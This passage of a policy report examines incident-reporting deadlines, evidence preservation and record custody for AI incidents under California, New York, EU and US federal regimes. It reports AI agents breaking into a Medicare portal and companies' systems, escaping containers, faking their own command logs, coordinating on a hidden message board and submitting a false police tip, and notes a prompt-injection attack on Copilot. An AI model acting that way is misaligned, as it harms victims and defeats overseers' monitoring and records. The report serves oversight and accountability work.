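| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | Optional amended report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
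| EU AI Act (in force) and Code of Practice (optional) | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Fines under the act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Public details as early as feasible | NIST and NSA; CISA where the law requires it | Root-cause analysis and after-action report | None |
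| White House demand (October 2026) | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a process still in design | Prompt remedy of any harm | None specified |

The state deadlines come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian act in an archive of AI laws, and from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. The European timetable comes from a summary of the Code by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk.

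The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, and BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, lists the maximum penalty as $1 million. New York's attorney general can also sue for a civil penalty, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists a higher maximum for repeat violations. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of $500 million in annual revenue, and a smaller share for companies with more revenue. A developer that files late probably has more to fear from a lawsuit or bad publicity than from the size of these penalties.

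### When the clock starts

A deadline could start when the incident happens, when someone at the company detects it, or when the company judges it reportable. Under the two state laws and the EU Code, it doesn't start when the incident happens, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

California's reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". An engineer may see an agent on the wrong side of a firewall weeks before a lawyer concludes that the event meets the statutory definition, and a company could call either moment the discovery. OpenAI staff saw the company's agents online in May, weeks before those in charge of incident response understood what the agents were doing.

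New York's act leaves developers little room to delay. Its 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company gains no time by putting off its decision. Under the EU Code, the reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which suits cases like Hugging Face, where the victim noticed first.

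The 24-hour rule in the two states generally does not cover loss of control until someone has been hurt, although a warning would do the most good before then. The rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already caused death or injury. An agent loose in a hospital's network that has not yet hurt anyone triggers no 24-hour duty, unless it has also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. New York's bill repeats California's definitions and this clause, so the RAISE Act probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach either.

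### Where the time went in three cases

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs that the company began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

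Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took far too long to email the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days if both dates are in Australian time.

The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. That afternoon it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and at 6pm it took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, after a representative of the responsible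 minister texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

The Philadelphia case has firmer dates. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false homicide tip at 11:27pm on 18 July, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had caught the tip before investigators saw it, but the police department still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports. The complaint combines the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the tip with the nine it then took to tell the police.

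Google's case has the least clear timeline. In May, its Gemini model broke into three real companies during a test run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI systems for developers. In one case, Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but it found a real one with the same name and guessed a password. In the other two, it used login details it found in public repositories. NDTV Profit's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During An AI Security Test* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the incidents came to light during the evaluation and that Google made sure the three companies knew. But ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told the affected developers about the problem only in late July.

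The two accounts may be compatible. Staff could have noticed the intrusions in May, and Irregular's July message could have concerned the general fault in its test environment, which had affected several developers. Neither account gives the date when the three companies were notified. Google also says it notified the authorities, but it did not publicly confirm the intrusions until 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). It saw no need for an announcement because, in its view, its safety checks had worked, with Gemini stopping by itself in each case.

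| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Three companies (Google) | Almost none, or two to three months | Unknown | Unknown; public after about four months |

A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between detection and notice. Neither the Medicare breach in Australia nor the false tip in Philadelphia met the state definitions, so neither New York's 72-hour deadline nor California's 15-day deadline would have applied. If New York's had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and Anthropic would have had to report the tip by 1 October, six days earlier. That would have removed about a third of the delay for the breach and less than a tenth for the tip.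 California's deadline would have moved the breach report two weeks earlier and left the date of the tip report unchanged.

To shorten the longer delay, a legislature would have to require monitoring or regular searches of old logs. OpenAI looked for incidents like the Medicare breach only after a much more visible one, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since said that it is reviewing tests back to November 2025. A regulator should want such reviews, but every old event they uncover starts a new reporting deadline. A rule could let developers report events that are already over in one batch after a review, provided they notify each victim promptly. It could also require every report to give the dates of the event, its detection and the decision to report, so that a regulator can distinguish slow detection from slow reporting at each developer.

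### What to send first and what can wait

On California's form, a developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same information. This is a sensible amount to require during an emergency, but neither state requires more. A developer that later finds the cause "may file an amended report", but does not have to.

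The EU Code eventually requires signatories to report much more: the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories provide updates every four weeks, so they don't need to know all of this in the first week.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia is a useful example of a first notice. OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and that the model had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This was a good start for a technician, but the email was presented as a tip about a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia spent the first days checking whether the vulnerability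 was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, later said that nobody had called the AI Safety Institute because the initial effort had gone into verifying and fixing the flaw and searching for further intrusion.

A first notice therefore needs to state near the top that an AI agent has already entered the recipient's systems, when it did so (with the time zone), and whether it could still get back in. The notice also needs to include the accounts and addresses the agent used, enough evidence for the recipient to check the claim quickly, and the phone number of someone who will answer at night. The sender should list what it does not yet know. At an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, Kwon apologised for the delay and told members that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI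 contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Motive, root cause and the full count of affected systems can wait for the final report, which should also openly correct any errors in the first notice. OpenAI's early explanation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, was in doubt a month later. If developers expect regulators to treat corrections as evidence of dishonesty, they will delay the first notice until they are certain of everything in it.

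### One incident from hour 0

Suppose a developer is subject to all three laws and has signed the EU Code. It is testing an agent on a practice copy of a hospital pharmacy system, and a version of the agent's underlying model is already on sale in Europe.

- Hour 0: The agent finds a live system at a Dublin hospital, logs in and overwrites 40 dosing records, which it takes for test data.
- Hour 31: A monitor flags the agent's outgoing traffic. The engineer on call stops the run and copies the logs.
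- Hour 33: She identifies the hospital and telephones its duty manager with the account the agent used, the times and a list of the changed records. She says she doesn't know whether any patient has received a wrong dose, then sends the same details in writing to the hospital and to Ireland's cybersecurity authority. The EU clock starts, and the first report will fall due between hour 81 and hour 393, depending on severity.
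- Hour 52: The hospital finds that one patient received a double dose and fell ill. The developer has now lost control of a model and caused bodily injury, so the event meets the Californian and New York definitions. Staff have not yet corrected every record, so other patients are in danger and the 24-hour rule applies, with a deadline of hour 76.
- Hour 60: The developer reports the injury and the remaining danger to the Irish authorities, and sends a first notice to California, New York and the EU's AI Office. New York would have accepted it until hour 124 and California until hour 412.
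- Day 9: A second set of logs shows that the agent changed 46 records. The developer telephones the hospital again and amends its reports.
- Day 70: After two four-weekly updates to the AI Office, the developer establishes that the practice system and the live one accepted the same password, and that somebody had removed a firewall rule to speed up the test. It has fixed both faults, and the hospital has checked its records.
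- Day 130: The final report to the AI Office is due at the latest.

The phone call at hour 33 protects the most patients, and neither state's law requires it. If the engineer had waited until the event met California's definition, the hospital would have gone another 19 hours without knowing which doses were wrong.

### The federal demand

On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It called disclosure a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. That reporting did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or what sanctions a company might face. The following week, the task force's leaders warned that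 they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of building the reporting process. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

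Neither the statement nor Michael's assignment creates an enforceable duty to report. That would require Congress to pass a law or an agency to make a rule under its existing powers. Developers may comply anyway, because the government can put pressure on them in other ways, and Anthropic did tell the White House about the false tip. According to MeriTalk (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, said on 17 October that the reporting process was a central priority and cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027, whether the period began with its creation on 4 October or the adoption of its charter on 15 October. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building the reporting machinery.

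A day after the task force's meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the reporting stage, in which organisations should meet any existing legal duties, including cybersecurity reports to CISA, and voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and with CAISSI, the AI standards and testing centre at NIST. Within eight days, one part of the government had told developers that disclosure was not optional and another had published guidance that made it optional, so a developer could reasonably ask which office to notify about an incident.

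### One door or many

A serious breach might require reports to California, New York, the EU, CISA and the securities regulator. The developer might also send voluntary notices to CAISI and the NSA and file a complaint with the police. Each recipient has its own form and deadline. In the first days, the people who can fill in the forms are often the ones who should be containing the agent.

California and New York have both left a way to reduce the duplication. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then satisfy SB 53 by declaring that it will follow the federal standard, but it violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. Because guidance documents qualify, if Michael's process set a deadline of, say, 72 hours without any sanction,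 California could designate it and make the deadline enforceable against every developer that had chosen to rely on it. The state would no longer receive its own copy of each report automatically, since the federal standard need not require one, and would depend on Washington to pass reports on.

Australia's experience supports a single point of entry for reports to government, because each office there told the next in turn and the body with the most relevant expertise was among the last to hear. One national desk could have alerted Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute within the hour. The main objection is that if a single desk overlooks a report, no other recipient can catch it. The Australian case also supports this objection, since everything that went wrong after 10 September began with one inbox. Such a desk would need staff around the clock, a telephone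 number that developers know in advance and a duty to acknowledge each report, so that a developer that hears nothing within an hour knows to try again.

Even if every country had an office for receiving reports, incidents that cross borders would remain a problem, and the Medicare, Hugging Face and visa cases could all have done so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries' public arrangements as of 31 August and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable ones for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A developer whose agent breaks into a ministry in another country may find that nobody there is responsible for receiving the report.

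Victims need notice directly from the developer, because waiting for an official to decide whether to forward a report adds delay. The reporting clauses of the two state laws do not require this. A security executive explains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices do ask developers to notify affected parties. He points out that organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had about a week after OpenAI's email before its own evidence of the breach began to disappear, and a company that Gemini entered in May would have had none left by September. The arithmetic is correct, although his firm sells incident response and he therefore has an interest in alarming readers.

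Victims and developers may also disagree about when to tell the public. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Staff in the Australian minister's office worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, and McDonald planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Secrecy made sense while the portal was open to attack. The case for waiting was weaker after Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, though the agency was still checking its logs for anything OpenAI had missed. A rule could give the victim a short, fixed period to fix the vulnerability before publication. A regulator could decide on any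 extension, since it has less reason than either party to fear embarrassment.

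## Preserving the evidence

A developer's notices and reports are its own summary of an incident. To check that summary, an outsider needs the records behind it, and some of those last only hours, as the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts showed. Companies also delete old logs on a schedule, rebuild machines that an intruder has entered and replace models with newer versions. Unless a developer decides in advance what to keep, these routine practices will destroy evidence even if nobody wants to hide it.

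### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues trace incidents involving AI agents to three kinds of cause: the developer's choices in building the system, the circumstances in which the agent worked, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. They list the records that would show which causes were present, grouped into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

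An activity log records all of a model's inputs and outputs, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any web pages or emails the agent read, its reasoning and its actions. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public advisories don't give enough information to tell which happened. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, although a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

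Fortuna (2026) writes in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that companies using agents often log only high-level status events. Such logs can show that an agent finished a task but not why it chose one route over another. He recommends recording every tool call with its inputs, output and time.

The model's exact version matters because developers change models often. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. A change log shows investigators which changes to examine, and the weights let them run the model again. Checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training, can help show when a model acquired a behavior. According to OpenAI, the research agents that built the July message board had trained during the period when earlier agents had a message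 board and unintended internet access. Tests on checkpoints from before and after that period might show whether the agents learned to build a message board then.

Prompts and settings can cause incidents without any change to the weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok raised an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. A problem with a tool can also look like a problem with the model. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that gives poor advice only because a limit on database queries sometimes stops it from looking up the customer's order. Its answers alone would suggest a faulty model, so the developer needs to keep records of tool versions, permissions and error messages too.

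The test environment needs its own record. In one evaluation run by the contractor Irregular, the developer's model was told it had no internet access, but the environment was connected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" listing the version, the configuration, who approved it and any changes. If someone discovers a faulty configuration months later, the receipts show which other tests used it.

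The three headings omit staff decisions, but the Hugging Face case is hard to explain without them. An agent's transcript cannot show why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. To find out, an investigator needs the alerts as staff saw them, staff messages and tickets, and interviews while memories are fresh. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but the company's response was outside their agreed scope.

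### What guidance asks for and what law requires

The federal practices of October 2026 give the most detailed list of what to preserve. As the National Law Review summarises it, developers should preserve model weights, checkpoints, environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, to the extent an investigation needs them. They should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that would let someone reconstruct what each agent did and how it reasoned. Rejected calls may be the only record of a near miss, but they are easy to overlook because they had no effect.

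A developer could destroy evidence by following two other pieces of advice in the same document too quickly. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, according to The Vanguard USA, and they tell developers to rebuild compromised environments. Both are sound security measures, but the developer has to copy the environment before discarding it.

NIST's report on its May 2026 workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, mostly describes work still to come. NIST may extend its log management guidance to cover events in a model's life cycle, forensic evidence and the origin of data, according to MeriTalk, but it has set no deadlines. ExecutiveGov reports that participants also wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to keep evidence, since cloud companies, model providers and resellers may each hold part of it. Such terms would matter in a case like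 Irregular's, where the contractor ran the environment and the developer supplied the model.

GovAI goes further and asks policymakers to specify by law what data frontier developers must preserve. Existing law requires developers to preserve far less than the federal list does. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted text for five years, but it does not list the logs or model versions to save after an incident. The EU AI Act requires documentation of a model's architecture, training, evaluation and safeguards. Signatories of the EU Code must also keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years.

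None of these rules ensures that the raw logs still exist when somebody discovers the incident. Under the third draft of the EU Code, which Ezell and colleagues quote, developers would report the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable", so a developer that had kept very few records could comply with a very incomplete report.

China has had a narrower preservation duty since January 2023. Providers of deepfake services must remove illegal synthetic content, preserve records and report to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must stop destroying relevant documents (a legal hold). But routine deletion may have removed the most useful logs before anyone expects a lawsuit.

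### A log that exposes changes

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it undetected. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. The same data always produces the same string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find other data that produces it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash, so changing an entry changes its own hash and every later one.

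Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand. This toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of letters in the new entry and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after entry 2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run started | 0 × 7 + 10 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Agent left sandbox | 10 × 7 + 16 = 86 | 86 | 90 |
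| 3. Alert raised | 86 × 7 + 11 = 613 | 13 | 41 |
| 4. Run continued | 13 × 7 + 12 = 103 | 03 | 99 |

Suppose the developer sends the latest hash, 03, to an outside party on the night of the run. A month later, someone changes entry 2 to "Agent stayed in sandbox", which has 20 letters instead of 16. If the forger doesn't change the stored hashes, anyone who repeats the arithmetic gets 90 where the log has 86. A more careful forger would also recalculate the later hashes. The log would then be internally consistent, but it would end in 99 instead of the 03 that the outside party holds.

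The mismatch proves that the log has changed since the developer lodged its hash that night. It does not show which entry changed or what the original wording was. If the developer had lodged a hash after every entry, the outside party could tell that entry 2 was the first one changed, but recovering the text would still require a backup. The outside party never has to see the log, so a developer can lodge hashes without revealing trade secrets.

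The method fails if the developer holds every copy of the hash. It could change entry 2, recalculate the rest and replace its stored 03 with 99, and every check would succeed. Extra copies on the developer's other servers would not help if the same person, or an agent with administrator rights, could change them all. The developer must be unable to alter the outside copy, whichever body holds it. It also needs to send hashes often, because it can rewrite any entry added since the last hash it sent without being detected.

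Even a perfectly protected log contains only recorded events. If the monitor had missed the agent leaving the sandbox, the log would have had three entries, with the hashes 10, 81 and 79. The developer would have lodged 79, and the log would pass every later check. Regular "still running" entries can reveal that a monitor has stopped, but not that a running monitor has never covered the place where an incident occurred.

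Records from other systems can reveal such gaps. If an action appears in a victim's records but not in the developer's, the developer's records are incomplete. Hugging Face matched the agents' recovered logs against its own platform's logs, according to its account in Schneier.

A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had faked command records by breaking out of their containers and replacing part of the software that carried out their commands. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes that they had missed. The software that writes the log therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

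### Who has handled the evidence

SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their evidence, or only say that they had found no sign of tampering. The investigators could say only that they had found no sign of tampering with the message board. Agents had administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues had seen agents try to delete messages and fail, so they thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much, but they had no transcripts from those last days. If OpenAI had added each message to a hash chain and stored the hashes elsewhere, the investigators could have tested for changes.

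A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence and when, so that tampering can be detected. For a copied disk, the record would include who made the copy, the machine, the time, the hash of the copy and everyone who received it afterwards. Guttman, White and colleagues note in guidance for evidence managers that digital evidence has preservation problems that physical evidence does not. For example, a perfect copy can still be misleading if someone chose the wrong data to copy.

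OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the limits of this set, OpenAI provided a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped the first. It found these with a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. A custody record for AI evidence should therefore include the search that produced each dataset, so that an outsider can see what the search might have missed.

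### Which agent did it

To attribute an action, an investigator has to connect it to one run of one agent, and through that run to a model version, a set of instructions and a responsible person. This is difficult when hundreds of agents, most of them copies of one model, take part in the same attack. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so investigators could not tell from the credential alone which agent had used it. The names the agents chose for themselves were also confusing. For a while, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, was a stage of a project.

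A separate, short-lived credential for each run would solve much of this. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July. Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue every role, key, service account and delegation token before anything goes wrong. The security executive writing in TechRadar complains that the federal practices list the model, its supporting software, the host machine and the network as layers to monitor but omit identity.

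A developer cannot rely on separate credentials to trace actions when agents steal or share credentials that belong to others. Any agent that read the Hugging Face credentials on the message board could have appeared in Hugging Face's logs as their owner. The developer also needs a network gateway that tags every outgoing connection with a run ID that the agent cannot change.

An agent that carries out an action may be following another agent's instructions. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from the same coordinator, directly or through other agents. A log that attributed each command only to the agent that ran it would omit the coordinator, so the log would also need to record who requested the work.

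### Behaviour that changes from run to run

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt may behave differently the next time. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the model version, the temperature (which controls how random the choices are) and the random seeds. These details help investigators replay an incident, but a website the agent used may have changed since, and if the incident involved hundreds of other agents, they would no longer be posting the same messages. Preserving the environment as well makes a closer replay possible, though rarely an identical one.

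An investigator who cannot repeat an incident exactly can still estimate how often the behaviour occurs by running many replays. If a model leaves its sandbox in one run out of 100, then 100 independent replays have about a 37 per cent chance of not showing it, and about 300 are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A developer's failure to reproduce an incident in a dozen tries is therefore very weak evidence that the behaviour will not recur.

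Such tests are possible only if the model can still be run. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack. This could preserve the evidence well if OpenAI also keeps the decryption key and the software needed to run the model. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour, so a developer would have to keep that data too.

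### Privacy and cost

More complete logs contain more private information. Participants at NIST's workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in the incident report and keep the full version, with anonymised user identifiers, for investigators who ask for it. This division is reasonable, but prompts can identify a person even without a name.

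Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data by default. If an agent causes harm under such an agreement, a thorough investigation may be impossible. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict criteria for granting these agreements, which might at least reduce misuse.

Privacy is a weaker reason to delete records of training and testing, where most of the 2026 incidents happened, because ordinary users are seldom involved. But those records can contain information that agents took from outsiders, such as Hugging Face's private code. Developers can delete private text later without breaking the log's chain if each entry in the chain contains only the hash of a separately stored record. After deletion, the chain would still prove that a record had existed and when, but not what it contained.

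Storage costs less than one might expect. Here is an illustrative calculation, in which the sizes and the price are assumptions:

- Transcripts: 1,300 transcripts × 5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) × 4 bytes = 26 gigabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing them costs about 50 cents a month.
- Environments: 30,000 agents × 20 gigabytes of disk each = 600,000 gigabytes, or $12,000 a month at the same price.

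By comparison, the outside investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse the transcripts and messages in six days. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete transcripts, but it may justify keeping full copies of environments only for runs that raised an alert and a random sample of the rest. For model weights, security is a bigger concern than storage cost, since each stored copy is one more that somebody could steal.

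### How long to keep it

As of 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping complete logs for a standard period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. They also recommend keeping logs longer for agents that can do more damage, such as those that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

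An extension helps only if someone notices the incident before the standard retention period ends. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days and the false police tip for 72, so under a 30-day limit both sets of logs could have been deleted by then. Reviews of old tests reach back even further. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 past evaluation runs and found the three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it was able to contact had not noticed the intrusion.

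These cases suggest that developers should keep the transcripts, configurations and decision records of training and evaluation runs for at least two years, even if no one has noticed a problem. Conversations with a chatbot that cannot act on other systems could still be kept for only 30 days. Once an event is under investigation, the developer should keep everything related to it until the inquiry and any court case have ended. The lodged hashes take up almost no space and contain no readable text, so the outside party can keep them indefinitely.

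A regulator could test whether a developer follows such a rule by choosing a run from 11 months ago and asking for its complete record. An article in the National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the federal practices with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident, because nobody has time to do so during one.

Developers should stop deleting data as soon as an alert fires, before anyone has decided whether the event is serious or reportable. OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage eight days after the alert of 27 June, and by then agents had controlled it for more than a week. An automatic hold would have saved a copy on the day of the alert without requiring anyone to admit that something had gone wrong.

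## Choosing who holds the records and who may read them

After an incident, a developer can keep the preserved logs and let outsiders read them, or it can give copies to someone else. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes what a government office needs before it receives such material: enough security to protect it, enough technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal powers to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. A custodian may hold the records through several changes of government, so it must also outlast its founders and be able to refuse politicians who want records suppressed or leaked for political advantage.

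Storing records and deciding who may read them are separate jobs. A developer could store its own logs, for example, while an outside body ruled on requests to see them.

### Leaving the evidence with the developer

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep the evidence and make it available to incident investigators on request. This keeps the evidence with the people and material needed to interpret it. The message board from the Hugging Face breach, for example, means little without the transcripts, the model and the engineers who know how the systems fit together. Leaving the logs on the developer's servers also avoids creating another copy that could be stolen.

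Because OpenAI had no legal duty to grant access, the outside investigators of that breach needed its agreement on what they could examine and publish. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

A legal duty to grant access would improve on this only if someone other than the developer decided who counts as an investigator, which questions they may ask and how long they may stay. Otherwise a developer could comply by admitting a sympathetic consultant for a few hours. The law would also have to specify who takes over the records if a developer goes bankrupt or another company buys it, because the new owner has little reason to pay for storing evidence of its predecessor's mistakes.

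### An industry exchange

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information exchange among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under an agreement they signed in March 2025, they share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include testing models and planning for incidents. The Forum set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. It hopes to admit other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments.

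Few arrangements would match this one on technical skill, because the information goes straight to the teams that build defences, who understand it and can use it the same day. Its obvious weakness is independence. A LessWrong comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that industry groups range from powerful and independent bodies to little more than publicity, and asks how many staff the Forum has, what its budget is and whom it answers to. The agreement's scope is also a problem. An agent that leaves its sandbox fits only loosely into one of the three categories, as evidence of a dangerous capability, and none of them covers how a company's staff handled an alert. The Forum would therefore lack much of the record of the Hugging Face breach.

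A second industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed a broader exchange. On 4 August 2026 the alliance, which has more than 120 members, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and preserve detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The alliance would analyse the reports and notify affected parties, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance, with no single vendor or industry segment in control of the findings.

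Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, doubts that SAFE is independent enough. He writes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that it would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers" and has no equivalent of NASA, which receives American pilots' safety reports but neither regulates nor employs them. He would let industry go ahead, because it builds faster than governments do, but wants public institutions to help design the categories from the start. He notes that the US government handed the internet's naming system to a private body first and left international legitimacy for later, and that it took about 20 years to settle who should oversee the system.

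Companies can also leave a voluntary exchange, and are most likely to want to after an embarrassing incident. Neither group could stop a departing member from taking its logs with it.

### A regulator

California, New York and the EU have each chosen a public office to receive incident reports. Governments can penalise companies that fail to report, a power no industry body has. New York's DIGIT will also review the safety frameworks that developers submit, so it can compare an incident with what the developer had promised to do about that kind of risk.

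A government agency can hold incident records without opening them to the public. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but nobody can obtain them through a public records request. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

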